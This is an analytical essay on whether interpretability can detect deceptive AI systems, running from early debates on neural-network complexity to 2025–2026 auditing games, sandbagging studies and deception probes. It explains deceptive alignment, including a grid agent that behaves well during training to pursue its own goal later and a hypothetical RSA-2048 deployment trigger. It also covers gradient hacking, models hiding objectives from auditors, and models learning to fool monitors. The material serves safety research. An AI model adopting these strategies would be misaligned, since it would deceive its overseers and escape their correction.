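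Christiano also thought that an overseer could leave much of a network unexamined. He distinguished failures in which a system breaks down from those in which it uses its intelligence to do harm. Training makes a part of the network intelligent only if that part does something on the training data. A system that does harm intelligently must therefore use parts that were active during training, so people can look for the danger by watching the network process real examples instead of analysing every possible input. He warned that this reasoning was "extremely subtle" and easy to get wrong.

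He later narrowed the task in another way, saying that an overseer needs to know what the model knows, which takes less than understanding everything it does. His example was linear regression. Having a computer fit a line to data is much easier than choosing the numbers by hand, but the fitted line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks. It is harder to say what knowledge a large network contains, and nobody had a procedure for finding out.

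### Spaghetti code

Dai guessed that if someone trained a human-level AGI purely for capability and then translated it into pseudocode, no team of people could understand the result, because it would have too many modules with too many interactions. He called it "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence (meaning the training process)", using programmers' term for a program so tangled that changing one part has unpredictable effects elsewhere. Barnett found this argument persuasive enough to quote to Filan in 2020.

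The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. Among $n$ parts, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

so 1,000 parts have 499,500 possible pairs, and 10,000 parts have 49,995,000. Ten times as many parts give about a hundred times as many pairs, before anyone considers interactions among three or more parts.

But real networks may not use all these pairs. The table compares a network in which every pair matters with two kinds that would be easier to study. In one, each part interacts with only 20 others. In the other, the parts form modules of 100, and researchers study every pair within a module but treat each pair of modules as a single interaction.

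| Parts | Every pair | 20 partners each | Modules of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 10,000 | 49,545 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 100,000 | 499,950 |

In both convenient cases, ten times as many parts take only about ten times as much work. With 10,000 parts, modules remove 99 percent of the interactions. GoogLeNet is somewhere in between, with about 10,000 neurons but only 6.8 million weights, so at most 14 percent of its pairs of neurons can be directly connected. However, neurons without a direct connection can still affect each other through other neurons, and a network might have no clear modules.

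Shah pointed out that tidy modules wouldn't be enough for people to understand a network reliably. A description of a module leaves out details, and someone who builds one simplified description on top of another may miss a problem that the details would have revealed. If researchers had a 99 percent chance of being right about each of 100 modules, and their mistakes were independent, they would have only a 37 percent chance of being right about all of them. Filan suggested retraining each module to behave more like its description. He hoped the remaining errors would then be unrelated and would make the system work less well without causing a catastrophe. Shah doubted this would work because he suspected that any good simplification would leave out details that matter.

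Researchers also can't count interactions between parts unless they know what the parts are. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers from across the field, that none of the obvious candidates works well. Single neurons and a transformer's attention heads each respond to several unrelated things. Whole layers are too coarse, and some features may be spread over several of them. A poor choice of parts can make a simple mechanism look tangled, so some of the apparent complexity might disappear if researchers found better parts.

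A later essay, *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, defends neural networks against this kind of complaint. It argues that they are probably the easiest to understand of the known ways to build general intelligence. Researchers can read any weight exactly, whereas measuring the strength of one connection in something more like a brain could be a massive undertaking. It attributes most of the difficulty to what the network has learned about rather than to the network's structure. Any system that knows the capital of every country has to store every capital, even if it is a program written by hand.

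That is a good answer to anyone who blames matrices for the complexity, but it doesn't reduce the work. It also applies only to complexity that comes from the world. A list of capitals is long but easy to check, since each entry makes sense without the others. Dai worried about interactions, and training may create many that have nothing to do with the subject being learned.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

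Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, went further than Dai. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argued that fully understanding an advanced AI is impossible in principle. He claimed that a superintelligent system acting in unrestricted domains would make some decisions that have no explanation that is both comprehensible and 100 percent accurate. He also claimed that, for some of the system's decisions, no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation.

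He illustrated the first claim with a network that uses 100 facts about a person to decide whether to approve a mortgage. Listing all 100 facts and every weight would be accurate but useless. An explanation that mentioned only the two most important facts would be clear, but it would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

The example supports Yampolskiy's argument only for some applicants. Suppose the two main facts put someone 20 points above the threshold for approval, and the other 98 together can't lower the score by more than 5 points. Then "these two facts were enough" explains the approval briefly, clearly and with complete accuracy. For an applicant only 2 points above the threshold, the other 98 facts could change the decision, so his argument holds. An explanation of a decision can be much shorter than an account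 of everything that happened inside the network.

His more general argument comes from data compression. An explanation has to be simpler than the full model but keep everything relevant to the decision, which he compared to making a file smaller without losing information. No method can do that for every file. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so at least two of the eight would have to share a shorter version, and nobody could tell which one it stood for. He concluded that some decisions have no shorter explanation.

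The theorem is correct, and most random strings can hardly be shortened, but it doesn't establish which decisions are like random strings. People can compress text and photographs because these contain patterns. Trained networks contain patterns too, as Olah's team showed when a small program reproduced the behaviour of GoogLeNet's curve detectors. Showing that an AGI would be impossible to explain would require evidence that its important decisions lack such patterns.

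Yampolskiy also appealed to Gödel's theorem that some true mathematical statements have no proof. He matched decisions with mathematical conjectures and explanations with proofs, and inferred that some decisions have no explanation. He conceded that the matching doesn't preserve what the decisions mean. An auditor would first ask why the network gave a particular output, and the matching also fails there because that question always has a finite answer, namely the calculation the network carried out. The calculation may be far too long to read, but Gödel's theorem is irrelevant to that problem.

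Yampolskiy is more convincing about human limits. He noted that anyone can convert a neural network into a gigantic decision tree, but that this makes it readable without making it understandable. He also compared a superintelligence explaining itself to people with an adult explaining conception to a five-year-old, who gets either a simplified story or something incomprehensible. But he asked whether one person could fully understand a completely accurate explanation, and Filan wanted far less than that. Filan allowed different developers to understand different subsystems, and he accepted small errors, much as an engineer can allow for random faults in a laptop. Filan's project could therefore succeed even if Yampolskiy's conclusions are true.

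### What understanding costs

A more practical objection is that understanding networks may be possible but too expensive. Filan and Shah debated this in the spring of 2020. Shah estimated that training an ImageNet classifier cost about $50. People had by then put perhaps ten years of work into understanding one such classifier, which at $250,000 a year comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the training cost. He thought they were maybe getting close to a "mechanistic-ish" understanding for that money.

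Shah expected the difficulty of understanding a network to grow at least in proportion to its size, and probably faster, because he didn't expect people to find readable modules easily even where they existed. Filan thought any estimate based on the image classifier work would be too high, because researchers had presumably learned a lot from it about what to look for, and Shah also expected later efforts to take less work. The two agreed on a rough estimate that the cost of training rises with the number of weights to the power of 1.6, so a network with ten times as many weights would cost about 40 times as much to train. Even if the effort needed to understand a network grew somewhat faster than its size, it might not grow faster than the cost of training.

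The absolute cost is still discouraging. Shah's estimate works out to about 37 cents per weight in GoogLeNet. At that price, understanding GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, would cost about $64 billion. The price per weight was likely to fall, but it would have to fall by a factor of thousands before a company would consider paying to understand a model of that size, let alone a larger one.

Dai feared that competition would lead companies to release increasingly capable systems whether or not safety methods were ready, and that costly methods would lose out. Having people study a translated network and give feedback on its reasoning during training seemed "impractically expensive" to him. Shah was less worried as long as takeoff was gradual, because he expected ordinary engineering to reveal most problems before they became catastrophic. He didn't think ordinary engineering would be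 enough if a single failure could be fatal.

Filan's own doubt was about labour. He wrote in his review of *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* that the progress since 2019 had involved inspecting all the weights and neurons by hand. Olah's partial answer was to find more people. He thought that neuroscientists and systems biologists already had many of the right skills, since they study circuits in brains and networks of proteins, and that they would find experiments much easier to run on neural networks. This could multiply the number of researchers several times over, but not by thousands.

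### Making the work smaller

Researchers could also try to reduce the work. One of the Clarity team's projects, *model diffing*, was a way to compare two networks and describe their differences in terms of concepts, so that someone who already understood last year's model could concentrate on what had changed. Hubinger thought an overseer could also use it to follow a network through training. How much work this avoids depends on how much each new model has in common with the old one, and on someone having understood the old one.

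Another commenter in the discussion between Filan and Shah argued that people understand laptops because engineers built them up over many years from parts they already understood. Shah agreed that developers could understand an AGI if they built it this way, one small network at a time, but he expected them to fall far behind competitors who trained everything at once. As a compromise, he suggested that developers train a moderately capable network in the usual way, work out what its modules did, and reuse them in a more capable network.

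Filan hoped to train networks to be modular from the start. Dai had made his prediction about systems trained only for capability, so it might not apply to a system whose training also rewarded simplicity. Filan thought such training was plausible partly because so few people had tried it. In 2021, he and several colleagues reported that trained networks usually divide more cleanly than untrained ones into clusters of neurons, with strong connections inside each cluster and weaker ones to the rest of the network. That is encouraging, but a cluster may not have a function that a person could describe.

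Tree regularization, which Barnett had discussed, suggests that simpler models may be less accurate. Shah looked at its results on its most demanding task, recognizing a type of consonant in recorded speech. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, the neural network scored about 0.95, and the small decision tree meant to stand in for it scored about 0.75. Shah accepted that models can be both accurate and interpretable on simple tasks, but he saw little sign of this on tasks like recognizing images. Filan replied that this was the first paper to try the method.

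### Larger language models

In 2023, Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shah and Nanda, tested whether circuit analysis would work on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, about 10,000 times as many as GoogLeNet. They studied how the model answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it outputs the letter for the answer it has identified as correct.

The standard methods worked on a network of this size, and the team found a small set of attention heads and other components that accounted for most of the behavior. Explaining what these components did was harder. Some heads seemed to identify an answer by its position in the list, such as third of four. But this explained only part of what the heads did when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, so a great deal of work by experts had produced only a partial explanation of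 one small skill.

Sparse autoencoders find features automatically, so they seemed able to replace much of this work with computation. In May 2024, Anthropic trained one with 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Many of the features were easy to recognize, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. But about 65 percent were never active in a sample of text, so most of the autoencoder's capacity was wasted. The autoencoder also missed some concepts. Claude could name all the boroughs of London, but the team found features for only about 60 percent of them.

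OpenAI published a similar study of GPT-4 in early June, using 16 million features. When the researchers replaced some of GPT-4's internal activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, its performance dropped to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. They thought a complete map might need billions or even trillions of features. Automation had removed much of the labour of finding features, but Anthropic's team estimated that finding every feature in every layer would take more computing power than training its model had.

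A complete list of a model's features would be very valuable for safety, since people could search it for anything dangerous. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, a debate between two alignment researchers, Charbel-Raphaël calls this "enumerative safety" and doubts that it can work. He argues that inspecting random parts of a model wouldn't be enough to rule out deception, so researchers would have to list every type of feature. He considers that procedure badly specified, and says that similar attempts on vision models didn't quite work. It would also be hard to know whether the list was complete. Researchers could tell that the features they had found left out some London boroughs because they had a list of boroughs to check against, but nobody has a list of all the dangerous ideas that a model might contain.

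In March 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported on a practical test of sparse autoencoders, which was to detect harmful requests, including some of a kind not seen in training. An ordinary probe was nearly perfect, but probes that used an autoencoder's features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests. The team decided to make research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

This test favoured ordinary probes in one respect, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to be most useful when nobody knows what to look for. Still, a tool that describes a model's features well should be able to detect a harmful request, and ordinary probes did this better with much less compute.

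In December 2025 the team announced a broader change of aims, from trying to reverse engineer networks completely to working on specific safety problems where it could measure progress, using whatever method worked best. Nanda himself had done some of the field's most complete reverse engineering, on the small network that learned to add. The change is significant evidence for the sceptics because people with the skills and resources to pursue complete understanding decided that their time was better spent on other things. It doesn't show that complete understanding is impossible.

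The rest of the field kept working on interpretability. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues thought mechanistic interpretability still had "considerable distance to cover" before making satisfactory progress towards most of its goals, and they recommended better methods and more use of the existing ones. Their definition of understanding is also less demanding than complete translation. It includes being able to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms for a practical purpose, such as controlling its behaviour, which people might manage without understanding most of the network.

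### Machines that do the inspecting

The human effort needed to explain each part of a network has fallen most where AI systems do the work. In May 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in a much smaller language model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages of text marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation, such as "references to films". It then used only this explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word in other passages. OpenAI scored each explanation by how well the predictions matched the neuron's real activations.

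Only a little over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3 percent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. The method also worked less well on larger models, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use it on an AGI. Later that year, Jing Huang and colleagues tested some of GPT-4's highest-confidence explanations. They found that the explanations were often wrong about when a neuron would fire, and that the neurons had little or no causal influence on how the model used the concepts described.

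The method is cheap, though. In 2024, researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an openly available model. That is less than a tenth of a cent per feature, compared with Shah's estimate of $250 for each of GoogLeNet's 10,000 neurons. At EleutherAI's price, labelling a billion features would cost under $900,000.

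The comparison makes machine labelling look better than it is, because Olah's team also studied how neurons connect, while a label describes only what a feature seems to respond to. Even so, the price has fallen so far that Shah's estimate is no longer a good reason to think that labelling the parts is unaffordable. It is still hard to know whether the labels are right and what the features do together. People can't check every label, since reading a billion of them at one per second, without sleeping, would take about 32 years.

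Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a race between interpretability and model intelligence in an April 2025 essay. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as early as 2026 or 2027. Interpretability was advancing quickly, but he wasn't sure it would be ready in time. Anthropic aimed for it to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. That goal is much more modest than Olah's original hope of translating a whole network into readable code, and it requires people to understand only the parts of a model that cause problems.

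As AI models become more capable, they get harder to inspect, but they could also become better at inspecting other models. Christiano proposed something close to this in 2018, with people using AI assistants to stay ahead of the systems they were training. People would still have to decide which of the assistants' findings to believe. They could check a sample by running experiments on the network, such as suppressing a feature to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. This would show roughly how often an assistant makes honest mistakes, but it could easily miss an assistant that deliberately misreports one feature and is accurate about the rest.

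## Whether looking inside would expose a deceptive system

An assistant that deliberately misreports a feature is the hardest case for interpretability, because it has reasons to keep people from understanding it. The image classifier GoogLeNet has a confusing neuron that responds to both animal faces and car bodies, but nothing made it confusing on purpose, and it doesn't change when people study it.

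Alignment researchers worried most about systems that would try to hide from inspection. Even Shah, who was more optimistic than most, told AI Impacts in 2019 that he couldn't really imagine AI causing human extinction without deceiving people. He expected less harmful attempts at deception to come first, and said he would be very surprised if nobody noticed them.

### Deceptive alignment

The standard account of how such a system might arise is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger and four colleagues. It uses the term "mesa-optimizers" for networks that have learned to search for ways to reach some objective. Training rewards such a network for reaching the trainers' objective, but the network may end up with a different one. More training should normally correct this, but a capable network could work out what its trainers reward and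 that training will change it if it scores badly. If its own objective concerns the future, it then has a reason to score well for now.

The paper illustrates this with an agent that starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. Its trainers want it to go to the top left corner, A, but its own objective is to reach the top right corner, B, as often as possible. It plays two episodes in training and three afterwards. If it goes to B in training, the trainers' algorithm permanently changes its objective to A. An agent that knows all this can reach B three times if it goes to A in both training episodes, but only once if it goes to B in the first.

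The agent doesn't have to be sure that waiting will work. Suppose it expects $m$ episodes after training, gives itself a probability $p$ of reaching them unchanged, and values late visits to B as much as early ones. Pretending then earns it $pm$ visits on average, compared with one for going to B immediately, so it does better by pretending whenever

$$pm > 1$$

With three later episodes, $p$ has to be more than one third. With 10,000 later episodes, a chance of one in 5,000 is enough, and a popular AI system handles far more than 10,000 requests after its release.

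According to the paper, this kind of deception requires three things:

- The system has an objective that extends beyond the next change to its weights. Otherwise it has no reason to care whether training changes it.
- It knows that training is selecting it for some objective, and roughly what that objective is.
- It expects the threat of modification to go away, either because training ends or because it can do something to stop it.

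A system could get the knowledge it needs for deception from ordinary inputs. The paper's example is a system that forecasts technology stocks, which might receive data about current AI and learn from that data about its own situation.

Studying an image classifier gives researchers no practice at detecting deception. GoogLeNet handles each photograph separately, and nothing in its training rewards it for influencing what happens later. The photographs also contain no information about how it is trained. Even when a researcher plants a flaw in such a network, the network does nothing to protect it. The work could still help, because a hidden plan has to be somewhere in the network, and people who can't find an undisguised mechanism are unlikely to find a disguised one. But it can't show how well the methods would work on a mechanism that was disguised.

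Hubinger and his co-authors considered having the training process select networks partly by their inner workings. They thought this was out of reach, mainly because transparency methods were too weak. They also worried that the training process might have to be better at finding problems than the network was at hiding them. If so, developers might first have to train a good enough inspector, which could itself be deceptive for the same reasons.

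### Barnett's argument

In November 2019, Barnett developed this worry into an argument against what Dai had called a "wave of optimism" about transparency tools. He split inspection into two steps. A tool $T$ turns a network $m$ into a description that people can follow, and an overseer $O$ reads the description and decides whether the network is deceptive. The verdict is

$$O(T(m))$$

so everything the overseer knows about the network comes through the tool. If an honest network and a deceptive one produce the same description, the overseer has to give both the same verdict, however intelligent it is. Any readable description also has to leave something out, since a complete one would be as hard to follow as the network.

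Barnett imagined a very flexible network that recognizes cars. It checks whether a scene is dark and adjusts its processing accordingly, which is sensible, so a tool summarizing the network might omit the check as a minor detail about lighting. But if the network has inferred that its makers will use it at night, it can also treat darkness as a sign that training is over. The tool would need to predict the network's future circumstances as well as the network does to identify the check as important.

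The obvious answer is that a good tool would have reported the check. Barnett replied that a tool able to recognize every detail a deceptive network might exploit could report whether the network was deceptive, leaving the overseer with nothing to do. He preferred to train a capable overseer directly on networks, without a separate tool.

He compared this to a method of generating images in which one network makes fakes and another learns to spot them. If the second network sees only a report on odd shadows and bad lighting, the first can fool it by getting only the shadows and lighting right.

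On this view, a checker has to be about as capable as the system it checks, and it can't depend on anything much less capable. Barnett admitted that his alternative doesn't work if the overseer is a person, because nobody can train a person to read millions of weights directly. Shah asked what examples the checker would learn from, and why it would then recognize deception in a real system. Barnett's proposal avoids relying on a less capable tool, but it needs examples of systems known to be deceptive, which nobody had.

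The argument works best against a single fixed tool. An investigator who notices a check for darkness can run the network on dark scenes, delete the check, or try another method, which may reveal problems the first one missed. Barnett also assumed that the network could arrange its own structure to avoid detection by the tool. This would require *gradient hacking*, a hypothetical ability of a network to steer its own training by influencing the updates. But developers could produce the same result without gradient hacking by retraining the network until the tool stops detecting problems.

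### Hubinger's reply

Hubinger agreed that there was little hope of catching a system that was already deceptive and was working out how to fool the tools. He wrote that anyone who had to decide whether an arbitrary model was deceptive had "already lost". Barnett thought this was probably too pessimistic. He expected a well-trained overseer to be very good at detecting deception unless the system was much smarter than the overseer.

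Hubinger's hope was to use the tools during training, so that the system never became deceptive. He had described part of the idea earlier that year in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which also explains why testing a system's behaviour isn't enough. Testing works well if the system can't tell training from use. Suppose it has behaved acceptably $n$ times, always with the same unknown probability, and that every value of this probability seemed equally likely beforehand. The chance that it will misbehave at least once in its next $m$ uses is then

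$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

After a million good results, the chance of any failure in the next 10,000 uses is about 1 percent.

A deceptive system breaks the assumption behind this formula because such a system looks for differences between training and use. Christiano had imagined one that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a number that nobody had managed to factor. The system could recognize the factors by multiplying them, but its developers couldn't find them to use in a test. Years later someone might publish them, and the system would start misbehaving. To catch it before then, an overseer would have to look inside and judge what the system would do in a situation that the overseer can describe but can't create.

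Hubinger tried to make this easier by requiring an inspection method to work only on the networks that training could pass through, rather than on every possible network. People could inspect each version with the help of an earlier one they trusted, in a form of amplification. If they found a problem, they could search the saved versions for the point where it began, halving the range each time, and retrain from just before it. Searching 1,000 versions this way would take about ten inspections.

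In his reply to Barnett, Hubinger suggested watching for the point at which a system stops being *myopic*, meaning that it starts to care about more than its immediate task. This has to happen before the system can become deceptive in this way, so overseers who detected the change could step in before the system had any reason to hide.

Inspecting a system for early signs of deception would work only if deception develops slowly enough for an inspection to take place after the first sign appears and before the system has fully learned to deceive. Shah, who agreed with Hubinger, stated this condition explicitly. The tools also have to detect the early sign reliably, and developers have to be willing to give up systems that show it.

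That last assumption has become harder to defend, because companies now build agents that work towards distant results. Caring about the end of a long project differs from caring about what happens after the next change to one's weights, but an overseer would have to tell the two apart inside a network, which is much harder than checking whether it looks ahead at all. Hubinger and his co-authors had expected far-sighted objectives to be most likely when the training task required them.

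*Relaxed adversarial training* also describes a system that isn't deceptive yet but would become deceptive if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. Such a system could pass every inspection during training without hiding anything. The overseer would have to predict how it might change after release, when those inspections have stopped.

### Harmful skills and repeated selection

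Christiano argued in 2018 that intelligent behaviour must have been practised in training, which offers some hope in these cases. He imagined aliens who breed people to solve mathematics problems. After some generations, the people solve every problem they are given and seem devoted to mathematics. If the aliens could read their thoughts, they might discover that the people work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop if they saw a way to escape. The aliens wouldn't have to stage an opportunity to escape to find this out, because the people have these thoughts on ordinary working days.

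The same reasoning applies to the system waiting for the factors of RSA-2048. The factors never appear in training, but the planning ability the system would use once it saw them has to develop during training, and so does any reasoning about why it should wait. An honest error may leave no such trace, because a part of the network that never does anything in training could fail in almost any way when a strange input activates it.

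An overseer who follows Christiano's argument knows where to look, but not what a harmful part looks like. For example, a system that answers questions will get plenty of legitimate practice at predicting what people believe. An overseer who sees the system using this skill still has to work out whether it would also use the skill to mislead them.

Christiano was more cautious about what developers should do after finding a problem. Suppose 200 of 1,000 trained models are flawed, and a check catches 90 percent of the flawed models without flagging any sound ones. If the developers discard the 180 it catches, 20 of the remaining 820 models will be flawed, down from 20 percent to 2.4 percent.

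If the developers train replacements in the same way and apply the same check, 2.4 percent of the models that pass will still be flawed. If they instead keep the 180 models and train each one until it passes, training will change the weights in whatever way gets the model through the check. That could mean removing the flaw or moving it somewhere the check doesn't cover. If half of the 180 are repaired and half are disguised, all 1,000 models will pass, and 110 of them, or 11 percent, will be flawed. The true proportion of disguised models could be much lower or higher, and the check's original 90 percent success rate can't be used to estimate it.

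Christiano warned that many rounds of such selection might remove the failures people could understand and leave the ones they couldn't. He thought developers with any doubts about their methods should treat a potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gave a similar warning a month later about training a model to look right in the researchers' own interface. Later experiments have shown that models trained against a monitor can learn to fool it.

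This creates a tension between two of Olah's hopes, auditing models and giving feedback on their reasoning. Auditing is safest if developers discard models that fail, but giving feedback on a network's reasoning means using what the tools show to train it. Even auditing becomes a mild form of training if developers keep adjusting their methods until a model passes.

### From rifles to hidden objectives

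Olah's team devised the *auditing game* to test whether their tools could catch problems reliably rather than by luck. In one example from *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a researcher modifies a classifier so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A colleague then has to work out what changed in the network, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the pictures it gets wrong. The researcher can choose a flaw that is hard to find, but the network itself isn't trying to hide anything.

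In 2025, researchers at Anthropic played a version of the game with a language model that they had trained to keep a secret about *reward models*, networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of a person. They trained the language model on invented documents describing about 50 strange preferences that reward models supposedly had, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films. The language model learned to exploit these preferences, including some that appeared only in the documents, and further training taught it not to reveal why it answered as it did.

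Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, says that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed. A company auditing its own model would have the data, so the result is encouraging in practice. It is weaker evidence that people could find a hidden objective from the network alone, especially an objective that developed by itself and that no document described.

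Later that year, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, recreated the model using Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The hidden objective was harder to elicit from their version. Prompting the original model to continue a third-person description of itself had revealed something about the objective in 11.4 percent of samples, but this almost never worked on the copy.

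A sparse autoencoder found a feature in the copy that was active when the model added a country's population in brackets, recommended a film, told users to vote, or used needless decimal places. The feature was also active on the invented documents, so the model seemed to have connected these unrelated habits with what it had read about reward models. But in the original Llama, the feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms. The researchers already knew the secret when they found the feature, and weren't sure it would have helped anyone who didn't.

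AI agents have since played the game, so it can be repeated many times. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both essential to winning. But Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agents, so they may do worse on unfamiliar models.

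### When the model hides better

In *AuditBench*, the largest test so far, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They trained each behaviour into the model using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They also trained the model not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other. The combinations produced 56 models.

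An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. It could always chat with the model. The table shows how often one of its guesses was right when it had different additional tools.

| Additional tool | Looks inside the model? | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| A helper that gets the model to continue plain text | No | 58.0% |
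| A helper that gets the model to write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| A helper that writes the start of the model's answer | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Tools for examining a model's internals were most useful on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made almost no difference on models that had the same weaker training but had learned their behaviour from conversations. On models with the stronger training, tools that had helped elsewhere often made the agent do worse. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any of the models.

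This is discouraging, but it differs from the failure Barnett described because the models had learned not to confess in conversation, and nobody had trained them to fool the tools that looked inside them. The investigating agent was also part of the problem. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues found that it sometimes barely used a tool, couldn't separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn good evidence into the right guess. A better agent might get more out of the same tools.

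A game at the UK AI Security Institute came closer to testing Barnett's argument because one team tried to defeat the detection methods. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that sandbag, meaning they hide their abilities by doing badly on tests. A red team prepared five models, two of which did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the red team could add distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives, to any of the five models. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers.

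The blue team classified only one model correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three honest models. Probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests and did much better than reading the models' answers. But the distracting behaviors also triggered the probes, so the team couldn't tell which flags were correct.

The blue team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. This time it classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than guessing. Training a sandbagging model on one correct answer from the test restored its full ability, but the same training sometimes improved the honest models too. For someone who only needs to know what a model can do, removing the deception may therefore be easier than proving it was there.

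The main game had only one blue team and two sandbaggers, so its result can't be used to estimate how often such methods would fail. The opponents were also people who could train the models however they liked, and a system that became deceptive by itself might hide less well. But the result does show that investigators can find real evidence of deception with probes and still be unable to identify the deceptive model.

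Investigators do much better when a model isn't hiding its objective. For *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted objectives in models, such as promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, then looked for features that a reference set of other models didn't explain. The features they found activated most strongly on passages that mentioned the dessert by name. But the researchers already knew roughly where to look, because they compared transcripts that showed the planted behaviour with ordinary ones.

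Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, describe an audit that succeeded without looking inside the models. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, but didn't train them to conceal it. An auditor had two hours to examine these and two harmless versions, with transcripts from an automated testing agent, and identified all five correctly. The agent's summary exposed only one of the saboteurs, because the evidence against the others was lost among some 2,100 conversations. The auditor found those two by reading the most suspicious transcripts.

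### Shah's deception neuron

In the same interview with AI Impacts, Shah imagined a more direct way to catch a deceptive system. Someone might search for the input that most strongly activates a neuron and discover that the neuron detects whether one person in a dialogue is trying to deceive the other. He called this a "straw version" of his view, but he expected capable systems to have concepts like deception and manipulation.

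He was right that such concepts would appear. In 2024, Anthropic found features related to deception and secrecy in Claude 3 Sonnet. But a feature that detects deception in a dialogue isn't necessarily active when the model itself is deceiving someone. A model needs the concept of deception to follow a spy novel, and an honest model that helps people recognize fraud would use it often. An overseer needs a sign that the model is trying to create a false belief at that moment.

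A recent probe is close to what Shah described. *AgentDecept* (2026) recorded the behaviour of AI agents that use software tools, including Google's Gemini, and fed the records to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash. It then used a probe on that model's activity to detect when the agent had falsified something. Given a random record with falsification and a random one without, the probe scores the first higher about 98 percent of the time.

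Even so, the probe would be hard to use as an alarm. When the researchers set it to give false alarms on 2 percent of ordinary steps, it detected 56.8 percent of the records with falsification. At 1 percent, it detected only 18.9 percent. A developer who checked 100,000 ordinary steps and 100 dishonest records would get about 2,000 false alarms and 57 detections at the first setting, and about 1,000 false alarms and 19 detections at the second.

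The probe also reads the internal activity of GLM-4.7-Flash rather than that of Gemini, the model doing the deceiving. GLM-4.7-Flash can detect falsification that shows in the record, but not a plan that Gemini left out of it. A probe on Gemini's own activity could in principle find such a plan.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes something closer to what Barnett wanted, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It extracted secrets from models trained to keep them, although it hadn't been trained to do so. On two of three tasks it did at least as well as the best methods that only questioned the model. Its training examples didn't have to include models known to be deceptive, which partly answers Shah's question to Barnett. But the secrets were simple, and the models hadn't been trained to hide them from a system that examines their internal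 activity.

To measure how well any of these methods detects deception, researchers need examples that they know to be deceptive or honest, and they don't have enough clear ones. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) consider this shortage the main obstacle to progress.

Behaviour can mislead people without being intended to. A stick insect deceives birds just by its shape. A dog that whines to go out and then plays in the garden may be tricking its owner, or may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player's bluff is more complicated because it depends on what the player thinks the opponent will believe. Overseers worry about AI systems that deceive like the poker player, but most test cases could be more like the dog. For instance, a model trained to lie to anyone called Alice may have learned an automatic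 response to the name, without any plan to deceive.

Natural deception is rare, so many experiments put a model in a story that encourages it to lie. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may be playing a part, or may have accepted the story as true. A probe that scores well on such examples might have learned to detect role-play. Researchers can investigate by varying the situation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. But a detector needs many kinds of example, and each kind requires a separate investigation.

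### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

In 2025, shortly after Amodei's essay on the race between interpretability and model intelligence, Nanda argued that interpretability would not reliably detect deception in superintelligent systems. He had once believed it was the only realistic way to do so, reasoning that a deceptive system can say whatever people want to hear, but that faking its internal processes should be much harder. He had come to think that people were holding behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability.

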